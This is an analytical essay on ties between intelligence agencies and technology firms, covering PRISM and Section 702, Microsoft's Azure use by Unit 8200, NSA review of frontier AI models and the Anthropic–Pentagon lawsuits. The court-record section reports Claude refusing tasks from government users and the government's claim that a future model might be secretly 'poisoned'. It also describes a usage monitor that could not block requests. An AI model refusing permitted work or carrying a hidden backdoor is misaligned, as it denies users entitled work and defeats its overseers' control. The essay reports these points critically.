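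In-Q-Tel's investment in D-Wave led to much less. In 2012 it joined a $30 million funding round alongside Jeff Bezos's investment company, but D-Wave's machines could not run the algorithm that breaks encryption. In-Q-Tel also backed the mapping firm Keyhole, which Google bought in 2004 and turned into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel received Google shares from the deal and sold about $2 million worth in 2005, a holding far too small to influence the company.

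The Wall Street Journal found in 2016 that In-Q-Tel had not announced more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments, and that nearly half of its trustees had a financial connection to a company it had funded. In-Q-Tel has conflict-of-interest rules, but outsiders can't check how it applies them to unannounced investments.

### Compelled access

On 6 June 2013 The Washington Post and The Guardian published slides leaked by Edward Snowden about an NSA programme called PRISM. The slides named nine internet services as sources of data, starting with Microsoft in 2007, followed by Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype and AOL, and ending with Apple in 2012. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of these companies. The companies denied giving the NSA such access, and later disclosures mostly supported them on this point.

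The law behind PRISM is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. It works in four steps.

1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to approve broad categories of foreign intelligence and the rules for collecting it. The court does not approve individual targets.
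2. An NSA analyst picks an account, such as an email address, that the analyst reasonably believes belongs to a foreigner outside the United States.
3. The government sends the address to the company that runs the account, and the company must hand over the messages. It can challenge the order in the same secret court, but it can't tell the customer.
4. The agencies store the messages and search them later.

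When U.S. intelligence agencies monitor foreigners, they also collect messages from Americans who communicate with them. If a target in Karachi writes to a cousin in Chicago, the agencies get the cousin's replies, and officials may later search for the cousin's messages without a warrant. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on these communications.

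Concentration makes this kind of surveillance much easier, because so many people around the world keep their messages with a few American companies that the NSA can reach those messages through a handful of legal departments. The companies have some power to resist, though not much. Yahoo refused orders under an earlier version of the law in 2007, and the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost, and the public did not learn how hard it had fought until the government released the papers in 2014.

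The NSA sometimes collected companies' data without asking them. In October 2013 The Washington Post, again using Snowden's files, reported that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the cables between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. The companies said they had not known, and they began encrypting the traffic. A company can therefore supply data unwillingly or without knowing it, and neither case would appear in a contract database.

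Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on renewing it. The House had voted 235 to 191 for a renewal in April, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up in June. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that surveillance continued because the court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

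The main dispute is over warrants. Supporters of the programme want to renew it before Democrats take control of Congress in January, possibly by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups want a separate vote and a rule requiring officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

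Congress is debating this without an important document, a court ruling from March. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which reproduces a WIRED report, says the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, but let the programme continue for another year. The administration's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on 13 September, and it had still not published the ruling when Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that auditors and the annual count could both miss searches that nobody logged. FBI director Kash Patel says that more than 99% of the bureau's searches comply with the rules, but that rate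 can only cover searches that officials recorded as searches.

### Infrastructure

In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a ten-year contract worth up to $600 million to build a private cloud for the intelligence agencies. Outsiders learned a good deal about it because IBM, which had offered a lower price, protested to the GAO, and Amazon then took the dispute to court and won. In 2020 the CIA replaced the contract with a larger one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, but the agency has not published how it divides the work among them.

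In 2021 the NSA chose Amazon as the sole supplier for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and the GAO found faults in how the agency had compared the bids. The NSA reviewed its decision and chose Amazon again in 2022. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 would also store secret material with Amazon, under a deal the British government had not announced.

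Cloud companies normally can't read what their customers store, and customers with secrets insist on that. An agency can depend heavily on a supplier that knows almost nothing about the agency's work. This protects the agency's secrets and the supplier's reputation, but it also removes one of the few outsiders who might notice an abuse.

### Bought data

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a telephone company. Data brokers sell similar information gathered from apps and advertisers. The government's lawyers argue that the ruling does not apply when an agency pays for the data like any other customer. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) quotes Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight comparing this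 to a police officer paying a landlord to be let into a tenant's flat.

Senator Ron Wyden uncovered the best-documented cases of intelligence agencies buying Americans' data. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told his office that it had searched purchased data on phones in the United States five times in two and a half years, without warrants. Wyden later blocked the appointment of a new NSA director until the agency let him publish what it had told him in private. In the letter he released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet use but said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

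Five searches are very few, and other agencies may be equally restrained with the data they buy, but the government did not know whether they were. A panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence reported in 2022 that purchased data covered nearly everyone, and recommended that the agencies first catalogue what they were buying. The report stayed secret until June 2023.

Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a letter in which more than two dozen groups, including the ACLU, called reform urgent because AI makes purchased data easy to analyse. They want Congress to address purchased data and Section 702 together. Otherwise, an agency that needed a warrant to search its own intercepts could still buy much of the same information from a broker.

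### People

Staff move openly between the agencies and the companies, so this channel is easy to document. General Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Keith Alexander, an earlier NSA director, joined Amazon's board the year before the NSA chose Amazon for its cloud contract. Although the timing looks bad, the GAO objected only to how the NSA scored the bids, and nobody has produced evidence that Alexander had any part in the award.

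Ties between technology companies and the US military became more formal in June 2025, when the Army commissioned four technology executives into Detachment 201, a Reserve unit that advises it on AI. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab and former research chief at OpenAI. They kept their civilian jobs, but as sworn officers they came under military law, unlike ordinary consultants.

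Hiring from outside also produces leakers. Snowden worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he copied the PRISM slides.

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*, the unit once stored the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. To record most of the population, it needed far more storage than its own servers had. The Guardian reported that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. It also reported that in 2022 the unit began storing recordings in a separate, customised area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit meant to store.

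The Guardian and two Israeli news organisations, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published the story on 6 August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit had stored recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank, and that officers had used them to plan deadly airstrikes. People inside the unit described the aim as "a million calls an hour". The unit usually kept recordings for about a month, and longer if an officer wanted them.

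Microsoft had already investigated once, after earlier press reports. In May 2025 it announced that an internal and an external review had found no evidence that the army had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. Lawfare quotes its conclusion that, "based on everything we currently know", the company had kept to its human rights commitments. The August report contained information that Microsoft's managers either had not known or had not looked for. *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the company opened an "urgent" external inquiry nine days after the August report.

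On 25 September, seven weeks after publication, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. By then the unit had apparently moved the data out of the country where Microsoft stored it and planned to transfer it to Amazon, according to Guardian sources cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*. The rest of the ministry kept its services, and an Israeli security official told reporters that the cut-off had not harmed the army's capabilities.

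In May 2026 Microsoft's country manager in Israel, Alon Haimovich, announced his departure. Several other managers reportedly left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft's headquarters had been investigating whether the Israeli office had been open with it about how the ministry used the company's systems.

Microsoft finished its review in June 2026 and promised stricter checks before it signs deals with security agencies, closer supervision of employees with foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. But neither Microsoft nor its law firm, Covington & Burling, looked at the stored data. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) explains that they used only the company's own business records because Microsoft said customer privacy required it.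 The review could establish that the ministry had rented storage in the Netherlands, but not whose calls were stored there or whether any of them had led to an airstrike.

Journalists found the surveillance, and Microsoft acted on it. No parliament, court or regulator did either. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections, so Israeli legislators have little reason to take up their complaints. European data-protection law applies in the Netherlands and Ireland, where the data was stored, but a regulator has to know about a database before it can inspect it. Microsoft was able to switch the service off, and it had reasons to do so. Employees were protesting, shareholder groups were asking questions, and the company faced legal risks in Europe.

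This kind of check is fast but unreliable. A company without protesting employees might have kept quiet, and the customer can take its business elsewhere. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reports that Israel has since moved some defence systems to Amazon and Google, which supply the Israeli government under a joint contract called Nimbus. In October 2025 the same three news organisations reported, from leaked documents, that Nimbus forbids Amazon and Google to cut off Israeli agencies for breaking the companies' terms of use. The documents also described a code of small payments by which the companies would alert Israel if a foreign court secretly obtained its data. The amounts were based on the country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels meant the United States (+1) and 3,900 meant Italy (+39). Amazon and Google denied evading any legal duty. If the contract terms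 are as reported, the two companies would breach their contract by taking the step that Microsoft took.

Relying on a supplier's control over its own service is also uncomfortable. When Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack, many people objected that a businessman had no right to decide. Microsoft's decision rested on the same kind of control. It was better justified, because Microsoft had published terms forbidding mass surveillance of civilians and checked its records before acting, but no public body reviewed the decision.

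### The limits of leaks

The leaked PRISM slide about "direct" access was genuine but misleading. It came from an internal NSA presentation, and its author was simplifying for colleagues. Millions of people concluded that the NSA could browse Google's servers at will. A year later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified material, published a fuller account that described how the government sends selected addresses to each company. The board would probably not have published this correction without the leak.

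Leaked numbers need similar care. Internal Microsoft documents put the Israeli military data in the Netherlands at 11,500 terabytes, and many readers took this to be the archive of calls. A rough calculation suggests that most of it was something else:

1 million calls an hour × 24 hours × 30 days = 720 million calls

If the average call lasts two minutes, a month of calls comes to 24 million hours of audio. Uncompressed telephone audio takes up about 29 megabytes an hour, so those recordings would need about 700 terabytes, or 6% of the total. Either the unit kept recordings for much longer than a month, or the total includes a lot of other military data. The Guardian said it was unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

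Leakers also choose what to take, and editors choose what to print. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of The Guardian, told a British parliamentary committee in December 2013 that the paper had published about 1% of the files it had received from Snowden. People who are content with a programme rarely copy documents about it, so a leak is more likely to describe an abuse than a case where the rules worked. Leaks also become dated. Snowden's files end in 2013, before the agencies had most of their present cloud contracts or any modern AI model, and they don't cover what replaced the programmes they describe. Leaks come mainly from countries with a free press. There is no comparable archive on Chinese intelligence and Unitree or China Telecom, but this is not evidence that Chinese agencies are restrained.

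A leak is most credible when someone with a motive to deny it confirms it. The US government acknowledged PRISM within days, and Microsoft found evidence in its own accounts that supported the Unit 8200 story. The claim that officers used the recordings to choose targets has no such confirmation and relies on unnamed intelligence sources.

### The NSA and the AI laboratories

The newest relationship began publicly, with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told several agencies to devise a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. Taking part is voluntary,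 and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

The NSA was a plausible choice for this because it employs people who attack and defend computer networks, and few other agencies could judge what a model like Anthropic's Mythos can do. The drawback is that the criteria are secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could widen or narrow the scope of its reviews without telling the public. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by PBS (2026), welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order defines the qualifying models too vaguely. The White House had anticipated such worries and insisted that it was not overseeing all new models.

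Within weeks, officials asked for limits on release as well as testing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government approved, the first known request of this kind before a launch. OpenAI released the model to the public in July. The administration finished its testing framework by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results or whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

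*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) goes considerably further, reporting that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several" of them, in what amounts to a secret regulatory regime. The article does not name a model or a source for this, so it is weaker evidence than the order's text, but the two are compatible. The administration can ban exports, cancel contracts and label a company a supply chain risk, so its requests can be persuasive without a licensing law.

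The NSA uses AI models as well as assessing them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The New York Times reported that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency therefore has a use for the same abilities that it is supposed to treat as a danger. It also depends on the supplier. In June the administration's dispute with Anthropic over exports temporarily cut off access to Mythos for the agency's red teams, the staff who test defences by attacking them. Defense One (2026) reported that they had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for security researchers.

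### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Any further work was to go through small teams in close contact with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that their unreleased models had found. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer and adds that Google was involved to a lesser extent. Nobody had broken the encryption, but the laboratories thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

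On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies ruled out an immediate threat and said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and would add safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They warned that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which AFP took as a sign that the work was continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). It is not known whether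 the companies accepted any part of the NSA's request.

There is a strong case for keeping the details secret. A software flaw can take a day to repair, but replacing encryption takes years, and anyone who learns the method in the meantime can read what others haven't yet protected. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their systems only in the first half of 2027, even after bringing that date forward by years. Officials also fear that China could steal the research. There is a good precedent for secrecy from the 1970s, when IBM engineers designing a cipher that became the American standard discovered a powerful method of attack that the NSA already knew. IBM strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the agency, kept the method to itself. When academics rediscovered the method around 1990, the cipher was already resistant to it.

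The main objection is that the NSA both defends codes and breaks them, so it can gain from a weakness that stays unrepaired. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the secrecy had also preserved America's advantage over other countries, whose ciphers had no such protection. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for more than five years, according to The Washington Post, and warned Microsoft only after losing control of its tools. Hackers then used the flaw in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Snowden's files also strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator it had promoted as a standard, and the standards body NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

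Outsiders also need details to protect themselves. Before Anthropic published a different set of results on 30 November, about the lattice problems that underlie some post-quantum encryption, it showed drafts to outside cryptographers. More than 20 of them formed a review group, concluded that the attack fell far short of threatening current standards, and asked the laboratories to share what else they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. The group's statement appears in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The undisclosed findings have had no comparable public review. Outsiders can only guess at them from companies' behaviour, such as Google's and Mozilla's announcements on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption.

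*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) defends the orderly release of the lattice results and blames the panic on commentators who would not wait. Others blamed the weeks of secrecy that let rumours spread. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the most useful distinction, arguing that researchers should be careful about what they disclose and when, but that nobody should slow the research itself. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so the argument also serves a commercial interest. It is still a good argument, because an enemy laboratory would not pause its own research.

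Secrecy of this kind is easier to arrange when so few companies can do the research. The NSA needed to talk to only two or three firms, and the matter stayed private for months. During that time the agency knew about a weakness in the internet's encryption that almost nobody else could guard against. There is no evidence that it exploited the weakness, and the laboratories' description suggests that doing so would have taken enormous computing power. The dates on which the companies reported each finding would settle the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish those dates once most systems have switched to the new standards, but they have not said whether or when they will.

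## Court records: Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the Pentagon in March 2026. A government has to answer a lawsuit, though it can ignore a leak, and the court papers give the most detailed public account of a dispute between a state and an AI supplier.

### How the dispute grew

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, begins with undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic allowed military uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

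In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and partly because Congress wrote the existing law before AI made such surveillance possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

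On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

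At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Taken literally, this would bar a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department.

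Michael wrote a four-page memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws with different routes for challenges. Companies can contest a designation under Section 3252 in a federal trial court, and Anthropic chose the one in San Francisco. Challenges under Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

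| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The harm | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, insertion of an unwanted function, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| Ruling | Lin, 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

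Congress wrote the 2018 law with foreign threats in mind. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, noted that the government had issued only one earlier order under it, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

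### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the San Francisco case without a trial because the government had not disputed the facts that mattered. Anthropic won four of its five claims.

The most important claim was about free speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the punishment would frighten an ordinary person into silence, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving it would have acted the same way anyway. Its lawyers argued that remarks made around a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic was publicly discussing how far the state should go in using AI.

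Lin relied heavily on the government's own words to assess its motive. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin answered that the same limits had applied for two years while officials praised the company, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The timing alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic's refusal and the publicity came in the same weeks. The memorandum is much stronger evidence, because Michael listed the publicity as a reason.

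Courts give the government more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it acts as a ruler. Lin held that this leniency did not apply, because a customer can end its own contracts but can't order other companies to stop dealing with a former supplier. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

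The second claim was about due process, the right to notice and a chance to reply before the government takes something away. Anthropic first learned the factual basis for its designation during the lawsuit. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, a basic mistake that an earlier reply might have corrected. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it. Any change requires a new version, which the Pentagon tests before it replaces the old one.

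Michael repeated the shutdown claim in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one, a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin noted that many defence software suppliers could attempt that, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and aired its objections.

Anthropic also won on the 2010 law. Lin read it as aimed at covert sabotage, not at contract terms that a company states openly. The Pentagon also failed to follow the required procedure. Its rules require the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The law also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his six identical letters. The government conceded that no statute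 allowed the ban on all business with Anthropic.

Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless" but ruled against Anthropic on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against agencies that had made no final decision or had not acted at all.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 law. The majority started from the law's words "any person" and held that, since the law does not mention an adversary, the Pentagon need not show bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

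The majority then took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear further refusals in work it considered authorised, even though Anthropic can't change a model after delivery.

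The public evidence of such refusals is thin. The best-known case occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin gave the incident little weight. The appeals court in Washington counted such refusals, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the company had since resolved them. The judges asked only whether the Pentagon's fear that Claude would fail soldiers was reasonable, without requiring proof, and gave the Pentagon considerable deference on national security.

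Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* warns contractors that ordinary safety training can now count as manipulation if it might disrupt what the government wants to do. The Pentagon still has to find that no milder measure would work, but the majority readily accepted its finding in this case.

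The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice required by the 2018 law, but called the error harmless because a reply from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This is the least convincing part of the ruling as reported. A right to be heard mainly protects people against officials who have already made up their minds, and the majority's reasoning weakens the right most in those cases.

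*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also rejected the free speech claim. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, mainly over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, but Trump nominated only the two in the majority, Katsas and Rao.

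The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which is fair as a reading of two differently worded laws. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, partly because Lin was also judging the insulting posts of 27 February, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only a formal decision. However, Hegseth signed both formal decisions on 3 March after the same dispute. The court record therefore does not settle the Pentagon's motive, although Lin published the evidence in more detail.

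### What the Pentagon can and can't forbid

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for companies that use Claude. But the surviving order is much narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced.

| Action | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon removes Claude from its own systems | Allowed |
| A contractor uses Claude to carry out a Pentagon contract | Forbidden once a contracting officer applies the order to that contract in writing, unless the contractor has a waiver |
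| The same contractor uses Claude for unrelated work | Allowed, but the contractor should be able to show that it keeps the two apart |
| A civilian agency uses Claude | Allowed |
| Agencies carry out the president's order to stop using Claude | Blocked by Lin's ruling |
| The military forbids its contractors all business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin's ruling |

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote that it may choose any supplier, as long as it follows the ordinary rules.

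On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor. Over the course of the case, the court docket lists one supporting brief for the Pentagon and many for Anthropic, including from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, former military service secretaries and 149 former judges. The number of briefs shows how many people the designation worried, but it is little evidence of who is right in law.

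On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In the other case, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court could take up the dispute.

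The Pentagon has not changed its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael's best example is a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Rozenshtein, who thought the designation disproportionate and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, illustrates the Pentagon's point by saying that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions.

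Michael has also described the disagreement as wider than it was in the negotiations. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the CNBC interview, in which Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Lin found it undisputed that the company had agreed to drop nearly all its restrictions except the two limits. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms, but the talks did not break down over those.

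Anthropic replies that a seller may decide what it sells. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and presented the limits as a judgement about what Claude can do. Daniel Castro of ITIF notes that suppliers in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely impose safety standards and operating limits. This argument fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. A developer that calls its model too unreliable to choose targets is describing its product, much as a crane maker does when it rates a crane for ten tonnes. A company that forbids lawful surveillance because it thinks the law is out of date is making a political judgement, even if many citizens would share it.

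Castro and Rozenshtein favour a third answer, that Congress should decide. They agree that Anthropic can refuse and that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. Rozenshtein tests the principle by imagining a different president in 2029, whose officials want to use xAI's models to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law. If xAI refused to support that work, the president should be free to drop the company. People who are glad that Anthropic could resist this administration might feel differently about a company resisting the next one.

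The third view has the best claim to democratic authority, but it offers no protection until Congress acts. Castro warns that in the meantime suppliers may leave the federal market or weaken their safeguards to stay in it. I therefore think contract limits are worth having temporarily, as long as the government remains free to refuse or end the contract and the company can object without punishment.

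Lin ruled that the government may not punish a supplier for arguing in public, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon may treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk. Neither court decided who should set the limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Judges rule on the claims that the parties bring, and no party asked either court to write such rules.

### What the papers reveal about power

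Lin's order describes Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block any requests.

One of the reasons Michael listed for the designation was that an Anthropic executive, talking with another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael listed the incident even though Amodei had since assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Other suppliers will have noticed, so a company that suspects misuse of its product now has a reason to keep quiet.

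The Pentagon could not quickly replace Claude. MeriTalk reports that by June, Michael estimated that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete. He had reason to sound confident, but if his estimate is roughly right, the Pentagon would need months rather than years to end its dependence.

The two sides also had very different amounts to lose. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. Lin's injunction came within a month and prevented most of the damage. A smaller company that earned most of its money from defence work would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms long before a judge ruled.

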